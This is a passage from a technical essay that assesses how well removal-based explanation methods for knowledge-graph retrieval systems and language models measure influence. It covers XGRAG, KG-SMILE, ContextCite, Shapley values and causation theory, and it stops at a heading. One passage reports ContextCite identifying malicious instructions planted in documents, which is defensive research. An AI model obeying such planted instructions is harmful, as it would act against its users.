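It is hard to tell how good an F1 of 0.62 is, because a method that labelled every element important would get the same score if 45 per cent of the elements were relevant. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.45. The score also varied between models, from 0.44 to 0.71 on the Goldilocks story alone.

Another result suggests that F1 is a poor guide to the quality of these explanations. Li and colleagues tried similarity thresholds from 0 to 1 for merging duplicate nodes in the Goldilocks story. F1 was highest, at about 0.83, for thresholds between 0 and 0.3. With a threshold near 0, the rule as printed would merge almost every pair of nodes of the same type, so all the people in a story would become one node. A user would learn almost nothing from a ranking of such nodes. Li and colleagues chose 0.7 instead because it did better on the ranking measures.

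Li and colleagues also checked whether nodes with high scores were central to the graph. They measured centrality by counting a node's edges and by PageRank, which gives a node more weight if well-connected nodes point to it. They report mostly strong correlations, but they kept only results with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large less than one time in twenty. In a graph of 21 nodes, the size of their worked example, a correlation must be about 0.43 or more to pass this filter, so every correlation they define as weak (0.4 or less) is removed before they count the strong ones.

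Even an unfiltered correlation would be hard to interpret. XGRAG removes more text when it removes a well-connected node, and the loss of text alone may change the answer more.

Similarity to the answer is a rough proxy for support. Suppose the answer to the film question is "The director of F was born in K." It doesn't mention the city C, so the node for C may well fall below the threshold, even though C connects the director to the country when t4 is missing. The sentence "The director of F was not born in K" contradicts the answer but would probably get a very high similarity score.

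In the worked example, the question is what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". The answer in the paper is "Gold watch", which is wrong because Della buys a platinum chain for a gold watch that Jim already owns. The node "Gold Watch" must still come first when nodes are ranked by similarity to that answer. XGRAG ranked it second, behind "Della", so Li and colleagues' measure gives XGRAG a reciprocal rank of 1/2 instead of 1. They nevertheless present the high score for "Della" as a success, because the model made things up when they removed that node.

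They acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity "may introduce inherent biases", and they recommend that future tests use human judgments of relevance or large language models as judges. They also restricted the test to answerable questions. Their description of the list is slightly inconsistent. In the main text, they compare elements with the model's own answer, but a table of symbols in the appendix refers to the correct answer. The two versions can produce different lists only when the model is wrong.

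### What Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues measured

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested KG-SMILE against the nodes they had marked as relevant to ten diabetes questions. Its average AUC, a ranking statistic on which chance gives 0.5, was 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1.

The individual results are more informative than the averages. At temperature 0, six questions scored 1, two scored 0.89 and two scored 0.50. Most of the perfect scores came from questions like "What is diabetic peripheral angiopathy associated with?", where a single triple can contain the answer. The two questions that scored 0.50 were both about diabetes in newborns, one on preventive lifestyle changes and one on molecular interactions. At temperature 1, the question on molecular interactions fell to 0.10, which is close to a reversed ranking. The recurring values 0.89 and 0.78 are eight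 ninths and seven ninths. Comparing one relevant node with nine others would give such values, so the sets of nodes were probably very small.

There is also some doubt about which questions the study used. The discussion of the results covers two questions about drugs (AUCs of 0.89 and 0.56 at temperature 1) that are not in the table of ten questions.

The KG-SMILE paper defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation reflects the true internal workings of the model. It measures this by correlating, across ten prompts, KG-SMILE's AUC with the benchmark accuracy that others have reported for the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper gives two different sets of correlations.

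| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | 0.933 | 0.070 |
| In the table | 0.976 | 0.846 |

The figures for temperature 0 agree well enough, but those for temperature 1 lead to opposite conclusions, because 0.846 indicates a strong relation and 0.070 practically none. The text describes the relation at temperature 1 as weak, but the table it cites shows a strong one.

The idea behind this measure has some merit. A model that answers correctly has probably relied on relevant facts, and one that answers wrongly may have relied on others. A faithful method would therefore agree with the marked nodes more often on questions the model gets right. But the accuracies come from outside the experiment, so they don't show whether the model answered these ten questions correctly, and it isn't clear how a prompt such as "What is glucose binding?" could have a benchmark accuracy.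 Easy questions could also raise both accuracy and agreement with the marked nodes, whatever the model was doing internally.

One of the other tests, called fidelity, does concern influence. It compares the similarities observed after each removal with those the fitted regression predicts. The fit was essentially perfect, with an average error of about $10^{-15}$ in the preferred configuration, roughly the rounding error of a computer. Real answers to perturbed prompts are very unlikely to follow a linear formula so exactly, so the regression probably had at least as many coefficients as runs. A formula with 20 coefficients can generally fit any 20 similarities, including random ones, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. A better test would use removals left out of the fit, as the tests for ContextCite do.

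To measure stability, the researchers added a triple to the graph and checked whether the highlighted elements stayed the same. They report that explanations were more stable at temperature 0, but the average score in their table is 0.91 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 0, nine of the ten results are perfect and the other is 0.10. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method could highlight the same wrong nodes every time.

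### Influence marked against support

The accuracy tests for both systems have a problem that larger samples would not remove. The argument has three premises:

1. An importance score estimates influence, because the method calculates it from what happens to the answer when the element disappears.
2. The lists of relevant elements approximate support. The researchers drew them up by judging the elements against the question or the answer, without removing anything.
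3. Some elements influence an answer without supporting it, and others support it without influencing it.

A method that measured influence perfectly would therefore lose points wherever the entities and relations that influenced the answer differ from those listed as supporting it.

The film example with t5 shows how large the loss can be. The graph contains t1 to t5, and the model has answered "N" because it misread t5. If removing t5 changes the answer to "K" and removing any other triple leaves it at "N", an accurate method gives t5 a high score and the rest 0. A person marking the relevant facts, as for KG-SMILE, would choose t1 and t4, and perhaps t2 and t3, but not t5. The accurate method's precision, recall and F1 would then all be 0, even though it found the fault that a developer would want to know about.

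XGRAG's list is less of a problem in this case. If it ranks elements by their similarity to the model's own answer, "The director of F was born in N", then t5 may well qualify, since it mentions both F and N. The second premise therefore needs some care for XGRAG, because resembling the answer is different from both supporting it and influencing it. The difficulty returns when the influential element doesn't resemble the answer. In the medical example, the hypertension node has little in common with the words "an association", so a method that reported its influence would probably be wrong by XGRAG's test.

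A program that only computed the similarity between each element and the answer, without removing anything, would get an F1 of 1 in XGRAG's test if it used the same threshold. Its ranking would also be perfect by every other measure in the table, because its output would be the same list that the test scores against. It would need far less computation than XGRAG. But its ranking would contain no information about influence, since it would be the same for a model that had ignored the graph entirely.

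A middling result such as 0.62 could therefore mean that the method measured influence badly, or that it measured influence well for a model that often relied on elements unlike its answer. The human judgments that Li and colleagues recommend would fix the problem with bridging entities such as C and with sentences that deny the answer. They would not show which explanation is right, because people who read the triples can judge whether the triples support the answer but cannot see whether they influenced the model.

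The researchers had no obvious alternative to compare the scores with. XGRAG scores an element by the effect of removing it, so repeating the same removal would only reproduce the score and perhaps show that the answers did not vary randomly. An informative test of influence has to use changes that did not go into the score, such as removing several elements together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test their scores by removal but do not check whether the high-scoring sentences support the response.

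### How often the two coincide

A defender of these tests can reply that the difference seldom matters in practice, because competent models mostly answer from the facts that support their answers. A list of supporting facts would then be a reasonable guide to which facts influenced the answer, and errors in the list should affect competing methods about equally.

The KG-SMILE results are some evidence for this reply. On six of the ten questions at temperature 0, the scores from removal ranked every marked node above every other node, which would be very unlikely if influence and support were unrelated. But most of the questions were of a kind that favours agreement between the two. XGRAG's restriction to answerable questions probably favours it too, because a model that cannot answer from the graph is more likely to be influenced by something irrelevant.

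Other evidence suggests that what supports an answer and what influences it fairly often differ. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports that after knowledge graphs were altered until their meaning and structure had changed drastically, models that used them performed about as well as before. It concludes that such models can process a graph in ways that do not match what people expect. Those models predate GraphRAG, so the result may not apply directly to it. Worledge and colleagues report a similar problem with training data, where methods for finding influential documents sometimes pick out documents whose content has nothing to do with the output.

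Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that caused it do not also support it. They found that giving a model these sentences greatly improved its ability to check its own statements. A lack of support can serve as a warning only because sentences can influence a statement without supporting it. Part of the improvement might come from the shorter text, since a few sentences are easier to check than a long prompt.

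Suppose the defender is right that support and influence agree for nine elements in ten. Then anyone could judge influence correctly nine times in ten by listing the supporting facts, without running the model again. The extra runs are useful because of the remaining one in ten, where these accuracy tests count a correct influence score as an error.

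## What removal shows when facts are redundant or needed together

Importance scores might still measure influence well even if the accuracy tests compare them with the wrong kind of list. Whether they do depends on how the facts in the prompt combine. Deleting one triple at a time works when each fact affects the answer separately. It can fail badly when the subgraph offers two routes to the same answer, because the model can use one route when a deletion breaks the other.

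### Removing one fact at a time

So far, a fact has counted as influencing an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. David Lewis based a theory of causation on it in 1973, and courts use much the same idea when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness.

For the film question, write $N$ for the set of triples in the retrieved subgraph. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model answers "K" when its prompt contains only the triples in $S$, and 0 if it answers anything else. Removing the triple $t$ on its own then gives the score

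$$\Delta(t) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{t\}).$$

Removing $t$ while keeping the rest of the prompt the same directly tests counterfactual dependence. If the answer changes, and neither random sampling nor a side effect of the deletion caused the change, then the answer depended on $t$. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

Single removals can predict the effect of larger removals, provided their effects add up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

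Scores for facts in a chain don't add up this way. Suppose F is too obscure for the model to know from memory, the temperature is 0, and the model names K only if the triples in the prompt connect F to K. (In the invented XGRAG example, by contrast, the model still named K without t1.) With t1, t2 and t3 in the prompt, removing any one of them breaks the connection, so each scores 1. Each score is correct, but they add up to 3 even though only one answer can be lost.

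If we add t4, which gives the director's country of birth directly, the model can reach K from t1 with t4, or from t1 with t2 and t3. Removing t1 still prevents the model from reaching K, but removing any one of the other facts leaves one of these routes intact. The scores for t1 to t4 are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The triples t2 and t3 now score 0, the same as a triple about the film's running time. Both scores are correct, because deleting either triple alone would change nothing. But a developer who deleted every triple with a score of 0 from the prompt would lose the answer. A high score is good evidence that the answer depended on the triple, but a zero is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the triple, or something else, such as a memorised fact, may have been able to replace it.

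### How often copies hide a dependence

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents, where a report may show a number in a chart and repeat it in the text. They chose questions for which they knew the relevant fact appeared more than once, and gave each of four models six pages that included the copy. They first hid the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, and then hid every location where they had found the fact.

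| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Still correct with the listed location hidden | Still correct with every known location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41 and 56 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the listed location but became wrong when they hid every copy. Hiding random lines with the same total area had a much smaller effect, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result. The samples are small, though, and some answers in the last column stayed correct because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

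Copies were fairly common in the benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues found a copy outside the listed evidence for 19.5 per cent of the questions in one test sample, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. A language model annotated the questions, and the two people who checked part of its work found that its errors were mostly missed copies.

Hiding one location where a fact appears tests whether that location is necessary for the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on the fact itself requires hiding every copy. If two places state the same fact, neither test can show which one the model read.

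Their remedy is to find the copies automatically and hide them together, which closed 78 per cent of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the annotated ones. It would not work for the film, because their program looks for passages that establish the fact on their own. Neither t2 nor t3 alone establishes the director's country of birth, but together they can replace t4. Knowledge graphs probably contain many cases like this, since a path through several edges often implies what a single edge states directly.

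### Overdetermination and actual causation

Philosophers call an outcome "overdetermined" when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a standard example, a forest fire caused by both lightning and an arsonist's match. If either alone would have burned down the forest, the fire does not depend counterfactually on either one. A simple counterfactual theory therefore implies that neither caused the fire, which is hard to believe.

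Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, responded by allowing the test to be run under changed circumstances. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. Likewise, the answer "K" depends on t2 and on t3 if t4 is missing, and on t4 if t2 is missing.

It is hard to say which changes of circumstance to allow, because with enough freedom almost anything could become a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) offers a simpler version of the definition, which only allows holding other features of the situation at their actual values. Under this version, a set of facts in the prompt caused the answer if removing the whole set, perhaps while holding some other features fixed, would have changed the answer, and no smaller part of the set passes the same test.

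In the film example, t1 passes by itself, and so do the pairs {t2, t4} and {t3, t4}. The pair {t2, t3} does not, because t4 would remain. So t2, t3 and t4 are each part of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports Halpern's suggestion that what people ordinarily call a cause corresponds to part of a cause in his definition. All four triples would then be causes of the answer, although removing triples one at a time gave t2, t3 and t4 scores of 0.

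Single removal measures counterfactual dependence on one element, which matches the definition of influence given at the start, under which t4 had no influence on its own. But a score of zero doesn't rule out that a fact contributed to a wrong answer. If t2 and t4 were both false and pointed to the wrong country, an auditor who relied on single removals would conclude that neither was responsible for the error.

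Another complication arises when only one of two available routes is active. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. We want to say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this pattern, called preemption, as one in which the other route is "prevented from operating". Halpern's definition gives the right verdict if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because the bottle would then have stayed whole without Suzy's throw.

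A language model may work in a similar way. It might copy "K" from t4 without combining t2 and t3, even though it would have combined them if t4 had been missing. Showing that t4 alone was the cause requires holding fixed what the model did internally with t2 and t3, which deleting triples from the prompt cannot do.

### Shapley values

Another response to redundancy is to divide the credit. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and share the proceeds. For a prompt, start with no triples, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one changes the result when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order:

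$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of triples and $P_i$ is the set of triples that come before $i$.

Four triples can be added in 24 orders. In each order, exactly one triple changes the answer to "K" when it is added, so it is enough to count how often each triple does this.

| Triple | What the prompt must already contain for the triple to complete the answer | Orders | Shapley value |
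|---|---|---|---|
| t4 | t1 only; t1 and t2; or t1 and t3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1/4 |
| t2 | t1 and t3 only | 2 | 1/12 |
| t3 | t1 and t2 only | 2 | 1/12 |
| t1 | t4, or both t2 and t3, with or without the rest | 24 − 6 − 2 − 2 = 14 | 7/12 |

These values add up to 1, and every triple that could contribute gets a nonzero value. Without t4, each of the other three would get 1/3. Adding t4 reduces t2's value from 1/3 to 1/12, although t2 itself has not changed.

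The 1/4 for t4 means that if someone supplied the triples in a random order, t4 would complete the answer a quarter of the time. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the answer came from t4, or that removing t4 from the full prompt would reduce anything by a quarter, since removing it has no effect. Most of the prompts in this average are fragments that the system never gave the model when it answered the user.

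*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents an extreme case in which three programs give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and any one of them would have been enough. Removing any one leaves the score at 14, so each program's importance is 0 when measured by single removal, but its Shapley value is 14/3.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy four conditions, which *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) applies to passages in a prompt:

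- The scores add up to the value of the whole context.
- Passages that make the same difference in every situation get the same score.
- A passage that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If the value is the sum of two separate measures, the scores for it are the sums of the scores for each.

This argument is strong if the aim is to divide credit. *MaxShapley* (2025), for instance, uses Shapley-style attribution to credit the sources behind a search engine's generated answers. But none of the conditions requires a score to predict the effect of removing a passage, or to show which passages can replace each other.

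The exact calculation runs the model on every subset of the facts, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ facts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) averages over all orders of the retrieved documents and notes that this is feasible only when there are few of them. When answers are sampled randomly, the model can give a different answer each time the same subset comes up, and according to *llmSHAP* (2025), the scores may then no longer add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset restores the sum, but it can make the model look more consistent than it is.

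### ContextCite and the test on new removals

In each run, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite keeps each sentence of the context with probability 1/2 and records the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original response. The model therefore doesn't have to write a new answer to compare with the original. ContextCite converts $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per sentence, using LASSO, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly 0. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

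Sparsity keeps the number of runs low. If only a few sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to how many matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores on removals that played no part in the fit. For each new context, they add up the scores of the sentences it still contains and treat the sum as a prediction. They then check whether the predictions rank the contexts in the same order as the actual probabilities. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation

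$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\bigr\},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_1} w_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_m} w_i\bigr\}\Bigr),$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the new contexts, $f$ is the probability of the original response and $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. A second test removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the response's log-probability falls.

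A 2024 evaluation of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks and two models that were small for the time, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat single removal, semantic similarity, and scores based on the model's attention weights and gradients. Single removal needed about five times as many runs on one benchmark, where articles averaged 166 sentences.

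ContextCite also did well at finding malicious instructions hidden in documents. On Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 per cent of one set of attacks and 85 per cent of another, with only about twenty attacks in each. A planted instruction is a favourable case because it usually acts alone and nothing else in the document would have the same effect.

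Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear formula would break down when many sentences repeat the same information, and they advised users to set aside a few removals to check it. Consistent with that suspicion, Yuan and colleagues later found that when a fact had a copy, the listed passage got about a third of the score it would otherwise have had, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies.

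The film example shows what such a check can miss. A linear formula fitted to $v$ over all 16 subsets of the four triples, without the logarithm and the penalty, has coefficients of 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8 for t1 to t4 and a constant of −5/16. It describes the model poorly. It predicts 9/16 when only t4 is missing and 7/16 when t2 and t4 are both missing, but the true values are 1 and 0. Yet its predictions are at least 9/16 for all five subsets that produce "K" and at most 7/16 for the eleven that do not, so a test that looks only at the ranking would not detect these errors.

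Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed or to test the scores on harder tasks. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs can approximate the effects of all single removals at once. For the film, a perfect approximation would still be 1, 0, 0, 0. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal can show if a claim came from the retrieved text or the model's memory. With 64 random removals per claim, ContextCite scored 0.507 on one model, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's proposed explanation is that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, so it doesn't force a choice between them. The ContextCite paper never claimed that the method could pass this test, but users may well expect it to.

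### Why one number per fact is not enough

Two facts can have the same Shapley values whether they are complements or substitutes. Each fact has a value of 1/2 when the model needs both (complements), and also when either one is enough (substitutes).

Single removal does distinguish these two models, because it gives 1 and 1 when both facts are necessary and 0 and 0 when either is enough. But it also gives 0 and 0 for a model that ignores both facts. With four facts, neither a more sophisticated score nor the two scores together can solve this problem.

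Suppose one model answers correctly if it has *a* or *b*, together with *c* or *d*, and another answers correctly if it has *a* or *c*, together with *b* or *d*. All four facts play the same role within each model, so any method that calculates scores from the answers, without favouring some facts by name, must give them equal scores. The scores must also be the same in both models, because the second model is the first with *b* and *c* swapped. Single removal gives every fact 0 in both models, and the Shapley value is always 1/4. These scores therefore don't show that *b* can replace *a* only in the first model and *c* can replace *a* only in the second.

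Whether one fact can substitute for another depends on both facts, and ten facts already form 45 pairs. A reader may be able to guess from the text that two triples mean the same thing, but the model may not treat them as interchangeable.

### Scores for pairs, and sets that are enough

The obvious reply is to score combinations. For two facts $i$ and $j$, with some set $S$ of other facts already in the prompt, the interaction is

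$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

It is positive if the two facts together contribute more than the sum of their individual contributions, and negative if they contribute less. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages this quantity over many sets $S$, giving small and large sets equal weight. The same average for the film, with all sets of the same size weighted equally, gives the following values.

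| Pair | Average interaction |
|---|---|
| t1 and t4 | 2/3 |
| t1 and t2, or t1 and t3 | 1/6 |
| t2 and t3 | 1/6 |
| t2 and t4, or t3 and t4 | −1/3 |

Unlike the single scores, the table shows that triples t2 and t3 work together and that t4 can replace the pair. Its values are still averages, however, so they don't show that t2 and t4 can replace each other only when t3 is present.

A negative value can also mean more than one thing. If either of two facts is enough and having both adds nothing, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If each fact alone gives the right answer half the time but the two together never do, the interaction is 0 − ½ − ½ + 0, which is also −1. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore uses a separate score for redundancy, which requires that either input is nearly enough alone and that having both adds little and does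 no harm.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size. A graph with 50 triples has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter, and it chooses which inputs to hide so that those few can be recovered from the results. In one example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive, but SPEX finds that the positive meaning comes from the pair. In a question with 128 sentences of context, the three sentences that SPEX ranked as the most important group of three were exactly those that people had marked as necessary.

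For 100 inputs, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth by using a pattern they found in language models. When a large combination of inputs matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. They also found that a linear formula like ContextCite's stopped improving as they added runs, while their own kept improving. More runs would not have fixed the linear scores, because a linear formula leaves out interactions.

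Even the reduced number of runs is large by the standards of the graph methods. KG-SMILE took about 25 seconds for 20 perturbations. At that speed, 2,000 runs done one after another would take about 42 minutes, and 20,000 would take about seven hours. Kang and colleagues also warn that people can take a long time to understand a long list of interactions.

Minimal sufficient sets, which contain enough facts to produce the answer and none that can be dropped, are easier to read. For the film they are {t1, t4} and {t1, t2, t3}, and the model answers "K" exactly when it has every fact in at least one of them. These sets also fit some recent theories of causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework* summarises, where a cause is a necessary member of a set that suffices for the outcome.

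Their use is limited because there can be a great many such sets (up to 184,756 for 20 triples) and because the description is complete only if adding facts to a sufficient set never changes the answer. In the previous section, the misread triple t5 (F, premiered in, N) changed the answer from "K" to "N". With t5 in the prompt, {t1, t4} might no longer be enough, and the explanation would then also have to list which facts must be absent.

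For short paths, though, the number of runs is a weak reason to report only single scores. Four triples have 16 subsets, so testing all of them takes fewer runs than the 20 KG-SMILE already uses, and about as many as KGRAG-Ex needs for an average question. Ten triples would take 1,024 runs, and twenty would take more than a million.

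## Score changes caused by the way an element is removed

Testing more combinations of facts won't help if deletion itself disturbs the model. In the exam question about the baby whose kidneys never formed, Balanos and colleagues changed the answer from "an association" to "a sequence" by deleting either the hypertension node or the label "has risk factor". Deleting the node left two relations with a missing end. Deleting the whole triple that contained the label removed more information but left a complete statement, and the answer did not change.

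Two simple explanations fail if we assume that the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. The word "hypertension" alone did not lead the model to "an association", because deleting the label changed the answer even though the word stayed in the text. The model also did not need the statement linking hypertension to oligohydramnios (the shortage of amniotic fluid), because deleting the whole triple did not change the answer.

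At least four readings remain:

- The gaps mattered. Both edits that changed the answer left a hole in the text. The model may have ignored the damaged path and answered from memory, which could well have produced the textbook answer.
- The word "oligohydramnios" mattered once it had lost its link to hypertension. It stayed in the path after both edits that changed the answer, and vanished from the path along with the triple.
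- The altered path led the search to different medical articles.
- The model's answers varied by chance.

The published runs can't decide between these. The message that names hypertension as the most important condition goes further than they allow.

Damaged text can't explain all of the score changes in KGRAG-Ex, though. Removing whole triples leaves the other statements intact, yet on both benchmarks it had the greatest effect more often than the other types of removal.

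### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers who work with images know this problem well. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out parts of an image shifted classifiers' predictions towards unrelated categories, and that LIME's explanations became indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan shifted the prediction towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

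In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trace the most concrete argument about this problem to Hooker and colleagues (2019), who argued that when a model does worse on an altered input, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the deleted information or handles the unusual input badly.

Hase and colleagues thought this argument too weak. They replied that if someone replaces part of the input to a single trained model and the prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model trained on inputs like the altered one, they argued, would be a different model.

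Their own argument is about what people expect a score to tell them. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data to treat as evidence. On an input unlike anything in the data, however, the output depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights. They imagine a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a placeholder symbol:

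$$\text{importance} = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{placeholder}).$$

The placeholder never occurred in the training data, so the model never learned what to predict for it. The same word could therefore get different scores in two models trained on the same data from different random starts. Each score would correctly measure how the edit affects that model, but it would be a poor guide to how the model uses the word as evidence.

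Their remedy is to also train the model on altered inputs. They added a copy of every training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But few operators of a GraphRAG system can retrain the language model, and if they did, the scores would describe the retrained model, not the one that answered the user.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to large language models, because their training text includes lists, fragments and typing errors. A list of three triples is probably as typical of that text as a list of four. A relation with a blank in place of its subject is less typical, and a model might treat it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

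### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the type of removal matters for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models classified texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews. The explanations under test were the 20 per cent of tokens that scored highest by the model's attention weights or by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. The researchers kept these tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then calculated how much of the original prediction survived:

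$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In the paper's example, the model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, a retention of 79 per cent. Filling the gaps with unrelated words gives 0.61, a retention of 39 per cent, even though the explanation is the same.

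They also compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should get about 50 per cent. These are three results for attention:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
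| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The top row is the most extreme of 28 comparisons. In 5 of them, changing the type of removal moved an explanation across the 55 per cent line, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points, so the type of removal often makes little difference, but there is no way to know in advance when it will make a large one. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews.

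These experiments altered four fifths of the text, while most graph methods delete only a triple or two, so the effects on graphs may be smaller. Comparing against random selections is relevant however much is changed. In another 120 tests, on the steps of models' written reasoning, a standard deletion measure and the win rate disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those the result was positive only on the standard measure. Removing almost any step lowered the models' scores, so a large drop did not show that the highlighted steps mattered more than others.

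The same doubt applies to XGRAG's top score for "Della". The model made something up after XGRAG removed her node and its triples, but it might have done the same after losing an equal number of other triples. It might also have made something up because the graph no longer contained the person in the question.

Even for a single word, the measured effect of removal can depend on the method. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word from a sentence with masking it after BERT, a small language model, had encoded the sentence. Over 728 comparisons, the two methods' measured effects agreed moderately for the strength of the sentiment and weakly for its category. After masking, the encoded versions of neighbouring words still carried information about the masked word. Deletion removed the word but also shifted the position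 of every word after it.

### Deletion, neutral replacement and renaming

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) observes that it is not straightforward to define what it means for part of an input to be absent. In the film example, the system writes t2 as "D's birthplace is the city C," and there are several ways to edit that sentence.

| Edit | What the model reads instead | What could change the answer |
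|---|---|---|
| Delete the entity C | "D's birthplace is the city ." | The missing fact or the damaged sentence |
| Delete the triple | Nothing | The missing fact or the shorter prompt |
| Replace the triple | "The running time of F is 94 minutes." | The missing fact or the new sentence |
| Rename C | "D's birthplace is the city C′.", where C′ is another name for C | The wording |

Deleting the triple is the natural way to find out what would have happened if the graph had lacked the fact. Deletion also shortens the prompt, which is part of the situation being studied in this case but a problem when the score is supposed to reflect the fact's content.

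Replacement keeps the length roughly constant, but no replacement is perfectly neutral. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small substitutions can push a text outside what the model was trained on. The filled-in review from Basu and Chakraborty reads "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not natural English. Triples are easier to replace than words because an unrelated triple is a complete sentence, but the replacement shouldn't bear on the question. The easily misread triple about F's premiere, for example, would be a bad replacement.

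Renaming an element keeps the fact and changes only the wording, but Li and colleagues treat it as another way to find important elements and compare it with removal on the Goldilocks story. Renaming had an F1 of 0.23, compared with 0.71 for removing nodes and 0.32 for removing edges. On the top half of the ranking, it did slightly better than node removal, with an overlap of 0.70 compared with 0.67. A high score from renaming could mean either that the model failed to connect the new name with the one in the question, or that it gave the same answer with the new name in it, which can change the answer's embedding.

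Renaming is more useful as a control. "PPHN" is a standard abbreviation for persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn. If replacing the full name with "PPHN" in the path also switched the medical answer to "a sequence", the model would be sensitive to the name, and the effect of deleting the node would be weak evidence that the answer depends on the condition itself.

### Whether the score covers the retriever

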